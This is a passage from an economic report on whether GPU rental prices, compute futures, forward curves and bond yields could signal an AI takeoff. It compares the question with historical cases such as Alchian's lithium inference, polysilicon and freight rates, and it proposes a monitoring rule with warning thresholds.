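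### Reading the curve in late 2026

In late November 2026, the 12- and 24-month rates for a B200 were below its on-demand price. The simplest explanation is that tenants and providers expected chips to become cheaper, which fits the surplus The Information reported that month.

Chips usually become cheaper to rent as they age. The H100's one-year rate fell by about 26% a year between early 2024 and October 2025. If traders expected the B200's rate to fall as quickly, they would expect its spot price to drop from $7.21 to $5.34 after a year, without any change in their view of AI. A one-year forward price of $6 would then suggest optimism about demand, even though it is below spot. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) puts the time between generations of Nvidia chips at 18 to 24 months, so a 24-month contract signed now will probably end after the B200's successor has arrived.

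The seller's finances also affect the rate. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats a compute capacity contract as a promise from a company that may fail before delivering. A tenant who pays a weak neocloud in advance will want a lower price, so a forward curve can slope down because lenders and tenants have become nervous about neoclouds.

With some strong assumptions, the curve can also put a limit on how likely the market thinks a takeoff is. A B200 that replaced engineers at their current pay would be worth about $65 an hour. Suppose the B200 will rent for $65 in a year if there is a takeoff and for $5 if there isn't. If *p* is the probability of a takeoff, the expected price is

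$5 + $60 × p

Each percentage point of probability adds 60 cents to the forward price. A one-year forward price below $7.21 would mean *p* is below 3.7%. If the price without a takeoff were $4, the upper limit on *p* would be 5.3%.

This limit applies only to a takeoff that makes compute very expensive within a year. The forward curve contains no information about a takeoff in which rents stay low. Tenants may also doubt that a provider would honour a $7 contract when the chip could earn $65, and if so, they wouldn't pay extra in advance to guard against such a rise. An option to rent a B200 at $20 would be a better instrument because it pays off only if rents rise very far, so ordinary fluctuations would barely affect its price.

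### Paying to avoid risk

Forward prices also differ from forecasts because some companies accept a worse price in return for certainty. The standard model of this comes from electricity, which is also hard to store. Bessembinder and Lemmon (2002) considered power producers and retailers, where the retailers buy at the wholesale price and sell to households at a fixed one. Their result is approximately

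forward price = expected spot price − a × variance + b × skewness

where *a* and *b* are positive. Variance measures how much the spot price moves around, and skewness measures how much larger its upward jumps are than its downward ones.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that charges customers a fixed $6 for work that takes one GPU-hour. The table shows its profit in a mild market, where rents change little, and in a spiky one, where they rise sharply during a boom.

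| Month | GPU-hours sold | Rent, mild market | Profit | Rent, spiky market | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80 | $2.50 | $280 | $2.50 | $280 |
| Normal | 100 | $3.00 | $300 | $3.00 | $300 |
| Boom | 120 | $3.50 | $300 | $9.00 | −$360 |

In the mild market, higher sales make up for higher rents, so the AI company gains little by fixing its rent in advance. The cloud company wants to sell in advance because its revenue varies from $200 to $420, but it has to offer a discount to find a buyer, which puts the forward price below the expected spot price. In the spiky market, a boom ruins the AI company. It will pay more than the expected rent to avoid that, so the forward price ends up above the expected spot price.

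The compute market of November 2025 looked more like the mild case. Rents had been falling for two years, and cloud companies needed signed tenants before they could borrow. If the companies accepted 15% less than the price they expected, the $3.91 corresponds to an expected price of $4.60, and the actual price was still 57% higher than that. A discount for risk can explain some of the error, but explaining all of it would require a 46% discount.

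Xing applies the electricity model to AI tokens and predicts that forward prices will exceed expected spot prices when demand is highly variable and prices are prone to jump. By April 2026 the market looked more like this. A forward price can therefore rise because tenants are more afraid of a shortage, even if nobody has raised their forecast of spot prices. That would make forward prices react more strongly both to the first signs of a takeoff and to rumours.

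Bessembinder and Lemmon's model leaves out speculators. If the premium for certainty became large, outside traders could earn it by taking on the risk, but they would need a standardised contract to trade. Competition among them would then shrink the premium.

### The planned futures contracts

A futures contract is a standardised forward contract that trades on an exchange. CME plans to list two (GPU1 and GPU2) on its New York exchange, NYMEX. The contracts follow Silicon Data's rental indexes for the H100 and the B200. According to Li and colleagues, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running for an average month.

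The contracts are cash-settled, so nobody delivers any compute. If an AI company buys a B200 contract at $7.00 and the index settles at $8.00, the company receives $1 × 730 = $730 from the other side. A company that will need 1,000 B200s for a month could buy 1,000 contracts. A $1 rise in rents would add $730,000 to its bill and earn it $730,000 on the futures. This hedge works only if the company's rent moves with the index, which is doubtful for the largest labs, which have private contracts.

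Cloud companies and their lenders have the opposite worry, that rents will fall before they have paid for the chips. SemiAnalysis considers lenders' lack of tools for pricing and managing this risk an obstacle to financing. The trading entrepreneur Don Wilson expects such contracts to reduce the cost of capital, according to Kutler (2026), in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*

As of early December 2026, CME's contracts were still waiting for regulatory review to end:

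- In August, CME announced that trading would begin on 5 October, as reported by Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*. The CFTC published its request for comment the same month.
- On 21 September the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026).
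- In November it extended the review again, by at least 60 days. This moves the deadline to 8 January 2027 at the earliest. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives the CFTC's main concerns as opaque rental prices and possible manipulation in a market with a few dominant suppliers.

CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, asked why the review was taking so long when Kalshi, an exchange known for bets on future events, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The CFTC received more than 100 responses to its request for comment (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

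Two other exchanges also plan compute futures. On 3 September, Nodal Exchange, which specialises in electricity contracts, and the data firm Compute Desk announced cash-settled futures on Compute Desk's rental index. They would cover Hopper chips, such as the H100, and Blackwell chips, such as the B200. ICE plans cash-settled futures on the NATIVX COIL Index, according to Finance Magnates. Ornn's index of completed rentals, which Ornn and ICE announced together, could also be the basis for a contract.

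The CFTC expects compute futures to be informative, and in its request it quotes Federico Bandi's view that they would help markets "to aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy". In the forum essay that proposed compute futures, this information would come from labs' trading. But labs already get most of their compute through long-term contracts, so they may have little reason to trade.

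### Manipulating the settlement price

An American exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For a cash-settled contract, the CFTC looks at whether the settlement price is reliable, timely and public, and whether it comes from a market with enough trading. Compute rental prices may not yet meet these criteria.

Suppose the settlement index averages 50,000 GPU-hours of rentals at $7 per GPU-hour. A trader has bought 20,000 futures contracts, which cover 14.6 million GPU-hours, so each 10-cent rise in the index earns the trader $1.46 million. The trader can raise the average to $7.10 by renting another 5,556 GPU-hours at $8, which costs about $44,000 even if the chips sit idle.

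If the index covered 50 million GPU-hours, the same manipulation would require buying 5.6 million hours. The trader would lose $5.6 million on those hours, even after reselling them at $7, and would lose money overall. As a rough rule, manipulation is profitable when the trader's futures cover more GPU-hours than the index does.

Cloud companies could manipulate a compute price index cheaply. The CFTC asks what would stop a provider from changing its advertised rate, moving chips onto or off a marketplace that the index tracks, or refusing to trade while the index publisher collects prices. If one provider has a quarter of the weight in an index of advertised prices, raising its rate by 40 cents lifts the index by 10 cents, even if it rents out no chips at the new rate.

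Another risk is that the firm that publishes an index could also bet on it. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) proposes a market for AI output in which the index publisher may sell forward contracts only if it covers each one with a matching purchase.

Manipulation of this kind would move a price by cents around settlement dates, so an observer would be unlikely to mistake it for a takeoff. The safeguards against it are more of a problem, because an outlier rule like the one in CF Benchmarks' draft can freeze an index when many providers raise their prices sharply one after another. Futures that settled on a frozen index would pay their buyers nothing for the rise they had insured against. Traders who knew this would not bid the futures up, because a futures price is a forecast of the index rather than of rents. The CFTC also asks whether listed futures would change how providers set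 their advertised rates, which could make today's spot indexes less reliable.

### Interest rates and bond yields

Economists have looked for beliefs about AI in a much larger market, the one for government debt. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2026) start from the reasons people save. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save for the future. If they think AI might kill them, they also have less reason to save. Borrowers then have to offer more, so real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise in both cases. In a standard textbook form,

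real rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth − ½γ² × variance of growth

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. At γ = 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% a year adds six percentage points to the real rate, and a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one. Greater uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution.

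Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared countries and found that medium-term real rates are higher where growth or expected growth is higher. Earlier research, much of it on shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship. If the theory is right, low long-term real rates suggest that investors do not expect a takeoff soon.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tests whether bond yields respond to AI news. It measures how US Treasury yields changed around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the release dates, perhaps because some outside experts already had access to the models.

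They compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates from the same years, and at many maturities the falls were larger than chance would explain. They also divided the releases into good and bad news for AI progress, according to whether forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected general AI earlier or later than before. The falls were concentrated around the good-news releases.

The fall in yields is surprising, since faster AI progress should raise them if investors expect it to bring growth. In the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. That outcome could be extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations for why yields could fall even if investors expect more growth. For example,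 AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save most of their income, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Yields also did not rise after the bad news. Andrews and Farboodi found a possible reason. On other Metaculus questions, even these releases looked like mildly good news for AI progress.

Bond yields therefore seem to respond to AI, but they would be hard to use as an alarm. Nobody knows which way they would move in a takeoff, and hopes of abundance and fears of extinction have the same effect on them in the basic theory. A forward price for compute is easier to interpret, because a jump in expected demand for AI work should raise it unless the supply of chips is expected to keep up. It also covers only the next year or two, while long-term yields depend on decades of growth, inflation and government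 borrowing. But the Treasury market is one of the most liquid in the world, so it is much harder to move than a compute price, which a rental of 5,556 GPU-hours might shift.

Researchers could apply Andrews and Farboodi's method to the compute curve, which would be a much better test than marking model releases on a price chart. At Galaxy's volatility of 130% a year, a typical price move over six weeks is about 45%. Averaging over 30 separate releases reduces the noise to about 8%, so only an average effect of around 16% or more would stand out clearly. Detecting a smaller effect would take more releases, and the labs took three years to make those 30. Forward prices may be less volatile than spot prices, which would help.

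A forward curve for compute would be more useful alongside one for the price of AI output. Sarantinos wants an exchange for AI output of a certified quality, whose forward curve would reflect how fast traders expect AI to progress. Suppose the one-year forward price of compute rose by 20% while that of a fixed quality of output fell by half. If profit margins stayed the same, traders would be expecting each GPU-hour to produce 2.4 times as much output. Rising compute prices would then point to growing demand for AI work rather than to a shortage of chips alone, because output would be getting cheaper and more plentiful.

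## Earlier cases in which prices revealed a technological change, or seemed to

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to identify the secret fuel of the hydrogen bomb, in what is probably the best-known case of an outsider learning about a hidden technology from a market. Most other precedents are less encouraging. In several, the price of a key input soared, then fell by about 90% while use of the new technology kept growing.

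### The hydrogen bomb

Alchian worked at RAND, where the engineers knew what the bomb contained but refused to tell the economists. He listed the candidate metals, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He looked up the companies that produced them in a government yearbook and got their share prices from a broker. Shares in one company, the Lithium Corporation of America, had risen far more than the rest. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and RAND's management soon told him to withdraw it.

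The RAND economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from stock prices that lithium was the fuel for a new hydrogen bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel. RAND destroyed Alchian's memo, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, repeated the analysis with stock prices from old newspapers.

| Company | Metal | March 1954 | All of 1954 |
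|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +28% | +461% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | +20% | +62% |
| American Smelting and Refining | Thallium | +15% | +61% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | −5% | +64% |

Share prices in the month of the test hardly distinguish lithium from thorium. The evidence for lithium comes from the months before and after. Lithium Corporation's shares had already gained 49% in January and 16% in February.

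Alchian's account doesn't match these prices. He remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, and writing his memo in January. The shares ended December at $5.125 and didn't reach $13 until 23 March, three weeks after the test. Either he misremembered the prices or he wrote the memo later than he thought.

Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, checked whether the 1953 prices alone could have supported the inference. Lithium Corporation's returns between mid-November and mid-December were significantly higher than its January-to-July average. But when Struby added April to December 1954 to the baseline, the difference was not significant until the end of March. The bomb may also have affected prices in those later months, so this doesn't cleanly refute the inference. Still, the answer depends on which months are in the baseline, and nobody in December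 1953 could have known that.

The company also publicly reported on 30 November that its nine-month profits had risen to $113,071, from $16,446 a year earlier. On 28 January, a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb", so its readers could learn of lithium's role without looking at share prices.

Alchian's question was easier than that of someone watching compute prices for an AI takeoff, who has to work out whether anything has happened. He knew that the programme existed and had to choose between four metals, so a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time. Comparing four similar companies also removed most of the effect of factors they shared, such as a rising stock market.

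The inference worked because the secret programme had to buy its input from outside companies, and one of them was small enough for the purchases to move its share price. Newhard left out Westinghouse and DuPont because they were too large and diversified for one metal to move their shares. The same problem would arise with a breakthrough at Google, which makes its own chips and earns most of its money outside AI.

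Alchian also looked at a share price, whereas a GPU rent corresponds to the price of the metal itself. Lithium cost $2,380 a tonne in 1952, $1,870 in 1953 and $2,200 in 1954. Someone tracking only the metal would have seen its price rise 18% in the year of the test but remain below its 1952 level. American production more than doubled between 1952 and 1954, which kept the price down. Lithium Corporation's shares rose more because they reflected years of expected sales, and its sales grew from $2.3 million in 1953 to $12.2 million in 1956. Share prices are a poor guide to today's compute market because they depend on the distant future, but that dependence was an advantage in this case.

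### Whale oil and kerosene

In the 1840s and 1850s, Americans who could afford the best lamp fuel burned sperm oil, which came from sperm whales. Its price nearly tripled, from about 63 cents a gallon in 1843 to $1.77 in 1855. An observer could have inferred from the price that good light was becoming scarce and that a substitute would be very profitable, but not what the substitute would be or when it would arrive. Cheaper fuels were already on sale, and by the late 1850s several factories were distilling kerosene from coal. In August 1859 Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania, which gave the factories a much cheaper raw material.

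Sperm oil became more expensive while kerosene was replacing it. Its price rose 81%, from about $1.41 a gallon in 1860 to $2.55 in 1866. Inflation during the Civil War explains most of this, since consumer prices rose by roughly 63%. The whaling fleet also lost dozens of ships in the war. After inflation, the increase was only about 11%, but the price of a product being replaced would be expected to fall. By 1870 sperm oil was back at about $1.35, and kerosene had fallen from around 59 cents a gallon to 26 cents in five years.

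The price of crude oil was no better a guide. A barrel cost an average of $9.59 in 1860 and 49 cents in 1861, a fall of 95%, while American output roughly quadrupled. By 1864 the price was above $8 again. Kerosene lamps were spreading throughout this period, so the swings mostly reflected the number of wells drilled and the course of the Civil War.

In an AI takeoff, human labour would correspond to whale oil and compute to crude oil. The two cases suggest that programmers' salaries could keep rising for some years after AI had started to replace them, and that compute rental prices could collapse in the same period.

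### Solar panels and electric cars

Polysilicon is the purified silicon used in both computer chips and most solar panels. In the early 2000s it cost about $30 a kilogram. Germany and then Spain began paying generous prices for solar power, panel makers came to buy more polysilicon than the chip industry did, and in 2008 the spot price passed $400. Producers couldn't respond quickly because a new polysilicon plant took two to three years to build.

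Few panel makers paid close to $400 a kilogram for most of their silicon. A panel then needed about 9 grams of silicon per watt, so at the spot price the silicon alone would have cost $3.60 a watt, when finished panels sold for about $4 a watt. Large manufacturers had long contracts at perhaps $70 a kilogram, or 63 cents a watt. They bought on the spot market only to keep their factories full, and they could pay a great deal for that last kilogram. Buyers did pay the spot price, but only in a small part of the market, so it was a poor measure of average costs.

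An observer in 2008 could reasonably, and correctly, have concluded that solar power was becoming a serious industry. More than 99% of the solar panels in use today were installed after the price of polysilicon peaked. A forecast that expensive silicon would hold the industry back would have been badly wrong. The price fell as new polysilicon plants opened, Spain cut its subsidies, and the financial crisis made projects harder to fund. It was about $55 a kilogram by the end of 2009 and $16 by the end of 2012, 96% below its peak. Annual solar installations rose more than fourfold from 2008 to 2012.

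The polysilicon shortage also led companies into expensive mistakes. The American start-up Solyndra built panels without polysilicon, which made sense when the material sold for $400 a kilogram, and went bankrupt in 2011. Other manufacturers had signed ten-year take-or-pay contracts when prices were near their peak. In 2016 a US court ordered a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld to pay the producer Hemlock about $793 million over such contracts. Some of the AI labs' compute contracts run for five years or more on similar terms.

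Lithium went through the same cycle a decade later. Lithium carbonate, which is used in electric car batteries, cost about 50,000 yuan a tonne in China at the start of 2021 and nearly 600,000 in November 2022. Global sales of electric cars grew from about 3 million in 2020 to 10 million in 2022. A typical car battery contains around 40 kilograms of lithium carbonate, so the price increase added about 22,000 yuan ($3,000) to the cost of a car. That was painful but not prohibitive, so demand held up and a threefold increase in car sales could raise the lithium price twelvefold.

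By the end of 2024 lithium carbonate cost about 75,000 yuan, 87% below the peak, even though electric car sales had grown by another 70%. Miners had expanded, and battery makers had used up stocks they had built up when they feared a shortage. Buyers had also rushed to get their cars before a Chinese subsidy ended in December 2022. Anyone using lithium prices to gauge electric car adoption would have been right in 2021 but wrong in 2023. Monthly car sales figures were public and showed adoption correctly in both years.

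In both industries, prices were high because a real technological shift had increased demand and supply was temporarily short. How high prices rose and when they fell depended on how long it took to build a plant or expand a mine.

### Freight rates

Shipping resembles compute more closely than metals do, because a ship's unused capacity can't be stored for later. Economists have also argued for years over whether shipping rates measure anything beyond the shipping market. *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike* (Kilian, 2009) used these rates to build a monthly measure of world demand for raw materials. Kilian averaged the monthly percentage changes in rates for dry cargoes such as grain, coal and iron ore, and chained the averages into an index. He then adjusted the index for inflation and removed its long-run downward trend, which came largely from better ships.

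Kilian was trying to explain oil prices and, like someone reading GPU rents, had to distinguish between very different causes of the same rise. Using his freight index and data on oil production, he separated three: supply disruptions, worldwide demand for commodities, and precautionary demand from buyers who feared a future shortage. Supply disruptions had small, brief effects. Precautionary demand raised the oil price sharply and immediately, while worldwide demand raised it more slowly but for longer. If compute behaves similarly, a sudden jump in rents is more likely to come from hoarding than from a gradual increase in the value of AI work. The comparison is loose, though, because oil can be stored, unlike compute.

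How much the index responds to demand depends on how much spare shipping capacity there is. When trade is slack, owners can bring idle ships back into service or run the active ones faster, so extra demand hardly affects rates. Once every ship is at sea and at full speed, extra demand can only raise rates. Suppose demand for shipping has an elasticity of 0.2 and grows by 10%. Rates rise by about 2% if supply has an elasticity of 5, and by about 61% if supply is fixed. A GPU index has the same flaw, so the share of chips already rented matters as much as the price.

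Kilian acknowledged that the supply of ships affects when freight rates move. Spare ships absorb the first part of a boom, so freight rates respond late. New ships then arrive and push rates down, sometimes before the boom has ended.

*Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) describes a boom and bust in ship rental rates. In 2001 a five-year-old Panamax, a mid-sized cargo ship, rented for $5,325 a day. The rate reached $61,000 by December 2007 and had fallen nearly to its 2001 level by 2011. A new ship takes 18 to 36 months to build, and owners ordered far too many. Ships on order rose from less than 10% of the existing fleet in 2001 to more than 75% in August 2008. An investor who bought a ship in December 2007 and sold it a year later lost 76%.

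Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two errors. Owners foresaw only about half of their competitors' orders, and they expected booms to last too long. In their estimates, 68% of a change in demand remains after one year and 31% after three, but owners acted as though 80% and 51% would remain. If cloud companies make the same errors, a boom in rents could end in a glut of chips even while AI keeps improving. The fall in H100 rents after 2023 looks a lot like such a glut.

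### Kilian and Hamilton

Hamilton (2019), in *Measuring Global Economic Activity*, found a mistake in how Kilian had built the index. Kilian had added up changes in logarithms, so his series was already a logarithm, and he then took the logarithm again. From 2008 he used the Baltic Dry Index (BDI), a daily average of freight rates, so his measure was in effect

ln(ln BDI + c) − ln(consumer prices) − trend

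The constant *c* depends on an arbitrary choice of starting month for the index. If the index starts in January 1968, *c* is −5.236. A fall in the BDI from 8,000 to 4,000 then lowers the measure by 0.20, but a fall from 800 to 400 lowers it by 0.65, although rates halve in both cases. If the index starts in January 1973, *c* is −5.694 and the second fall lowers the measure by 1.20, nearly twice as much. Dozens of published studies had used the index before Hamilton noticed the problem.

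In 2016 the freight-rate index was far lower than in the financial crisis of 2008–09, although the global economy had not collapsed. Hamilton attributes much of the record low in freight rates to an oversupply of ships. He found that industrial production tracked the world economy much better than freight rates did. Even production figures through June gave a better picture of that year's growth than freight rates through December.

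In *Measuring Global Real Economic Activity*, Kilian (2019) admitted the coding error but argued that correcting it changed little. His results on oil prices still held, and the 2016 slump became less extreme relative to 2008. He also replied that shipowners build ships in response to earlier demand, so an oversupply is a delayed effect of a boom, not an independent cause. He had designed the index to capture demand for raw materials, which companies order before they produce anything, not to track world output.

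These are fair points about his research on oil, but they do less to justify using a price as an alarm. Someone who looked at freight rates in early 2016 would have been misled whether the excess ships came from an earlier boom or elsewhere.

The argument over trends also applies to compute. Kilian removed a straight-line trend, while Hamilton preferred to compare each month with the same month two years earlier. The one-year H100 rate was $2.40 in April 2026, only 2% above its level in the second quarter of 2024. But the rate had been falling by about 26% a year until October 2025, and at that pace it would have reached $1.46 by April. The actual rate was 64% above that trend. Because the two methods give such different results, anyone who sets up an alarm should choose the method in advance.

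The evidence is more encouraging over longer periods. Jacks and Stürmer (2021), in *Dry Bulk Shipping and the Evolution of Maritime Transport Costs, 1850-2020*, estimate that demand accounted for 49% of the variation in freight rates between 1880 and 2020, making it the largest single influence on the price of this unstorable service. The supply of ships accounted for 22%, fuel prices for 11%, and other causes for the rest.

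### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The biologist Paul Ehrlich believed that population growth would exhaust natural resources and make them more expensive. The economist Julian Simon believed that high prices would lead people to find new supplies and substitutes. In October 1980 they signed a $1,000 bet on five metals that Ehrlich chose, with $200 each on chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The loser would pay the change in the basket's value after inflation.

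All five metals had become cheaper by 1990. Tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60%, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. HumanProgress' *Luck or insight* puts the fall in the basket's price at 36% after adjusting for inflation, but that is too small to match the cheque, which was for 58% of the stake. The 36% is probably the fall before adjusting for inflation, since consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade and 0.64 / 1.58 leaves 41% of the original value.

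Simon's timing was lucky. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, reported the argument that metal prices were at a peak in 1980 because of the second oil shock. In *Luck or Skill?* (2009), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski repeated the bet for each of the 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007, and Ehrlich would have won 61% of them. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) also concludes that Ehrlich should usually have won if he had chosen his basket carefully.

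These results aren't strong evidence for either man. The 98 periods overlap heavily, so they contain only about as much information as ten or eleven separate decades. Winning six decades out of ten could easily be chance, since a fair coin gives at least six heads in ten throws 38% of the time. The result also depends on how prices are adjusted. When HumanProgress divided them by hourly wages instead of adjusting for inflation, Simon won 54% of the periods.

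Our World in Data finds that the real prices of the five metals have hardly changed since 1900, while copper production has grown 40-fold and nickel production 250-fold. Industrialisation and electrification transformed demand for these metals but had no lasting effect on their prices. A rapid transformation can still affect prices temporarily. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* attributes the surge in commodity prices after 2000 to China's unusually fast industrialisation.

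### Where compute fits

The cases differ in how quickly supply responds, whether buyers have substitutes, whether anyone can store the good, and whether informed buyers use the open market.

| Case | Time to add supply | Substitutes | Storable | Informed buyers in the open market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium, 1954 | A year or two | Liquid fuel, far less practical | Yes | The government bought from listed companies |
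| Crude oil, 1860s | Months | Coal and other lamp fuels | Yes | Yes |
| Polysilicon, 2008 | 2–3 years | Other panel types, thinner wafers | Yes | Mostly on long contracts |
| Lithium, 2022 | 1–2 years to expand a mine, longer for a new one | Few at first | Yes | Partly |
| Dry cargo shipping | 18–36 months | Few | No | Yes |
| The wager's metals | Years for mines, less for scrap | Many | Yes | Yes |
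| Compute | 1–3 years for large additions | Other chips, smaller models | No | Mostly on private contracts |

Compute supply responds to price about as slowly as shipping or polysilicon did, so over a year or two, Dwarkesh Patel is probably right to reject the comparison with the wager's metals. But the supply of compute grows very fast even without a price increase. Tripling each year, the world's computing power grows 40-fold in less than three and a half years, whereas copper production took more than a century to grow that much. A shortage could therefore send rents very high, but they would be unlikely to stay there as long as metal prices sometimes have, unless demand kept growing as fast as supply.

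Users of compute have more substitutes than shippers do. They can switch to a smaller model or rewrite their software, and a lab can move work to Google's or Amazon's own chips. This limits how far GPU rents can rise and means some of the extra demand would never appear in an H100 index. Wartime bomb designers and car makers had fewer substitutes, which is one reason lithium could become twelve times as expensive in 2022.

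GPU-hours cannot be stored, so there are no stockpiles to soften a sudden increase in demand or to flood the market afterwards, as stored lithium did in 2023. Tenants can hoard leases, but they pay for every idle hour. Spot rents should therefore follow current conditions more closely than the price of a storable metal. The drawback is that expectations about next year mostly affect forward prices, not spot rents, whereas they could move Lithium Corporation's shares directly.

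Compute compares worst with the earlier cases in the openness of its market. Hundreds of companies hire ships at prices that brokers report, and in 1954 anyone who knew about the bomb could buy shares in its supplier, since American law then did little to stop insider trading. AI labs get most of their chips under private contracts. The closest match is polysilicon in 2008, when large manufacturers had fixed prices and everyone else competed for what was left. Its spot price rose more than tenfold because demand for solar power was growing, but someone who used the size of the rise to judge how fast solar would grow would have given up on it when the price fell in 2009.

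## How forecasters and governments could use the signal

Forecasters learn more from how far compute rental prices are from their expected level than from the prices themselves. H100 rental prices fell throughout 2024 as new chips reached the market, and a forecaster who had accounted for the extra supply would have learned little from the fall. Useful monitoring therefore starts with an estimate of what rental prices would be if AI were improving at its usual pace.

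### Building the monitor

1. Choose a fixed basket of chips. It should cover at least two generations, such as the H100 and the B200, on both on-demand and one-year terms. Each price series should come from the same publisher throughout.
2. Adjust for quality. Averaging the percentage changes in each series avoids having to decide how many H100s a B200 is worth. When a new chip enters the basket, the forecaster runs the old and new baskets side by side for a few months and then joins them, so that the new chip's higher price doesn't count as an increase.
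3. Estimate the expected rent from the growth of supply, the usual growth of demand and the ageing of the chips.
4. Record the surprise, which is the percentage by which the actual rent exceeds the expected one.

The third step can use the price equation with one extra term. With *d* and *s* for the expected changes in ln D and ln S, and *a* for the value a chip loses because newer ones are better,

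expected change in ln P = (d − s) / (εd + εs) − a

Suppose demand normally grows 2.4-fold and supply triples each year, demand has a price elasticity of 1, and supply doesn't respond to price. Rents then fall by 20% a year. If ageing takes another 7.5% a year off an H100's rent, the total fall is 26%, which matches the actual fall in the one-year rate between early 2024 and October 2025. Other splits would match it too, so the total is more reliable than the separate estimates behind it.

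Supply is the easiest part to observe. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia's data-centre chips by owner and separates those already deployed from those being installed and those only announced. The number being installed gives a forecaster some notice of the next few months' supply.

The table below applies the 26% trend to the one-year H100 rates from SemiAnalysis, starting in October 2025.

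| Month | Expected rent | Actual rent | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.70 | 0% |
| January 2026 | $1.58 | $1.78 | 13% |
| February 2026 | $1.54 | $2.08 | 35% |
| March 2026 | $1.50 | $2.35 | 57% |
| April 2026 | $1.46 | $2.40 | 64% |

The surprise is about the same if the forecast starts from the second quarter of 2025 instead of October, which was the lowest month. The expected rent for April is then $1.48, and the surprise is 62%.

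The elasticity of demand matters far more. Suppose a memory shortage had left the supply of compute 15% below plan by April. At an elasticity of 1, the expected rent would rise to $1.72 and the surprise would shrink to about 40%. At 0.2, the expected rent would be $3.30, and the actual rent would be 27% lower than expected. A forecaster should calculate the surprise with several elasticities and be wary of a warning that appears with only one of them.

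### What would count as a warning

The threshold for a surprise should depend on how much rents normally move. Stanford University's Takeoff Tracker is a set of economic indicators, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes a rule for interpreting them that would also suit rents. A reading between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the range expected from past behaviour counts as mild evidence of a takeoff, and a higher reading counts as strong evidence.

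The next table shows how much the rent would have to rise over 13 weeks, relative to the expected rent, to reach each level. We assume that the logarithm of the rent follows a normal distribution.

| Volatility per year | Mild evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +18% | +39% |
| 65% | +31% | +71% |
| 130% | +73% | +191% |

Galaxy estimates that GPU rents have an annual volatility of 130%. At that level, a rent would have to almost triple in a quarter to count as strong evidence. One-year contract rates are probably much less volatile, which is a good reason to base the alarm on them. Between January and April 2026, the one-year H100 rate rose about 45% relative to its expected level. That is strong evidence if the normal annual volatility of contract rates is 40%, but only mild evidence if it is 65%.

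Higher rents alone shouldn't trigger a warning, because late shipments and hoarding can raise rents as much as a takeoff can. A reasonable rule would require most of the following changes to happen together and last 13 weeks.

| Series | Change that supports a warning | Most likely false cause |
|---|---|---|
| One-year rents | Strong evidence for at least two generations of chip | Late deliveries |
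| Number of chips rented | Faster growth than before | Hoarding |
| Customers' total spending on AI | Faster growth than the supply of compute | One popular product |
| Token price for a fixed quality of output | Steady or falling while spending rises | A price war between labs |
| Rates on 24-month contracts | A rise nearly as large as in spot prices | Lenders that insist on long contracts |

The token price deserves the least weight of the five. It helps mainly to rule out a plain shortage, in which customers pay more for the same work.

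Thirteen weeks is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and responding quickly. Rents often move by more than a third in a month, so four weeks would be too short, although a surprise that lasts that long is worth investigating. A three-month delay in chip deliveries could keep rents high for a full quarter, so 26 weeks would filter out more false alarms. But if AI research is speeding up, a longer wait also allows more progress before the alarm. In the feedback model with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, 13 weeks covers about two thirds of a doubling in software quality at the start, and about two doublings a year later.

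The rule's condition on customer spending would probably have prevented a false alarm in 2023, when start-ups drove up compute rental prices with investors' money.

In 2026 the surprise passed 35% in February, and Anthropic's annualised revenue roughly tripled in a quarter. The rule would probably have produced a warning in May, if the number of rented chips also grew faster. It is debatable whether that warning would have been correct. AI's share of Anthropic's research grew rapidly between March and August, which looks like what the monitor should detect, but there is no agreement that a takeoff began that year.

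By November 2026 the pattern had weakened. Since May, the B200's 24-month rate had risen only half as much as its spot price, so the condition on long contracts would have failed.

### How much an alarm should change a forecast

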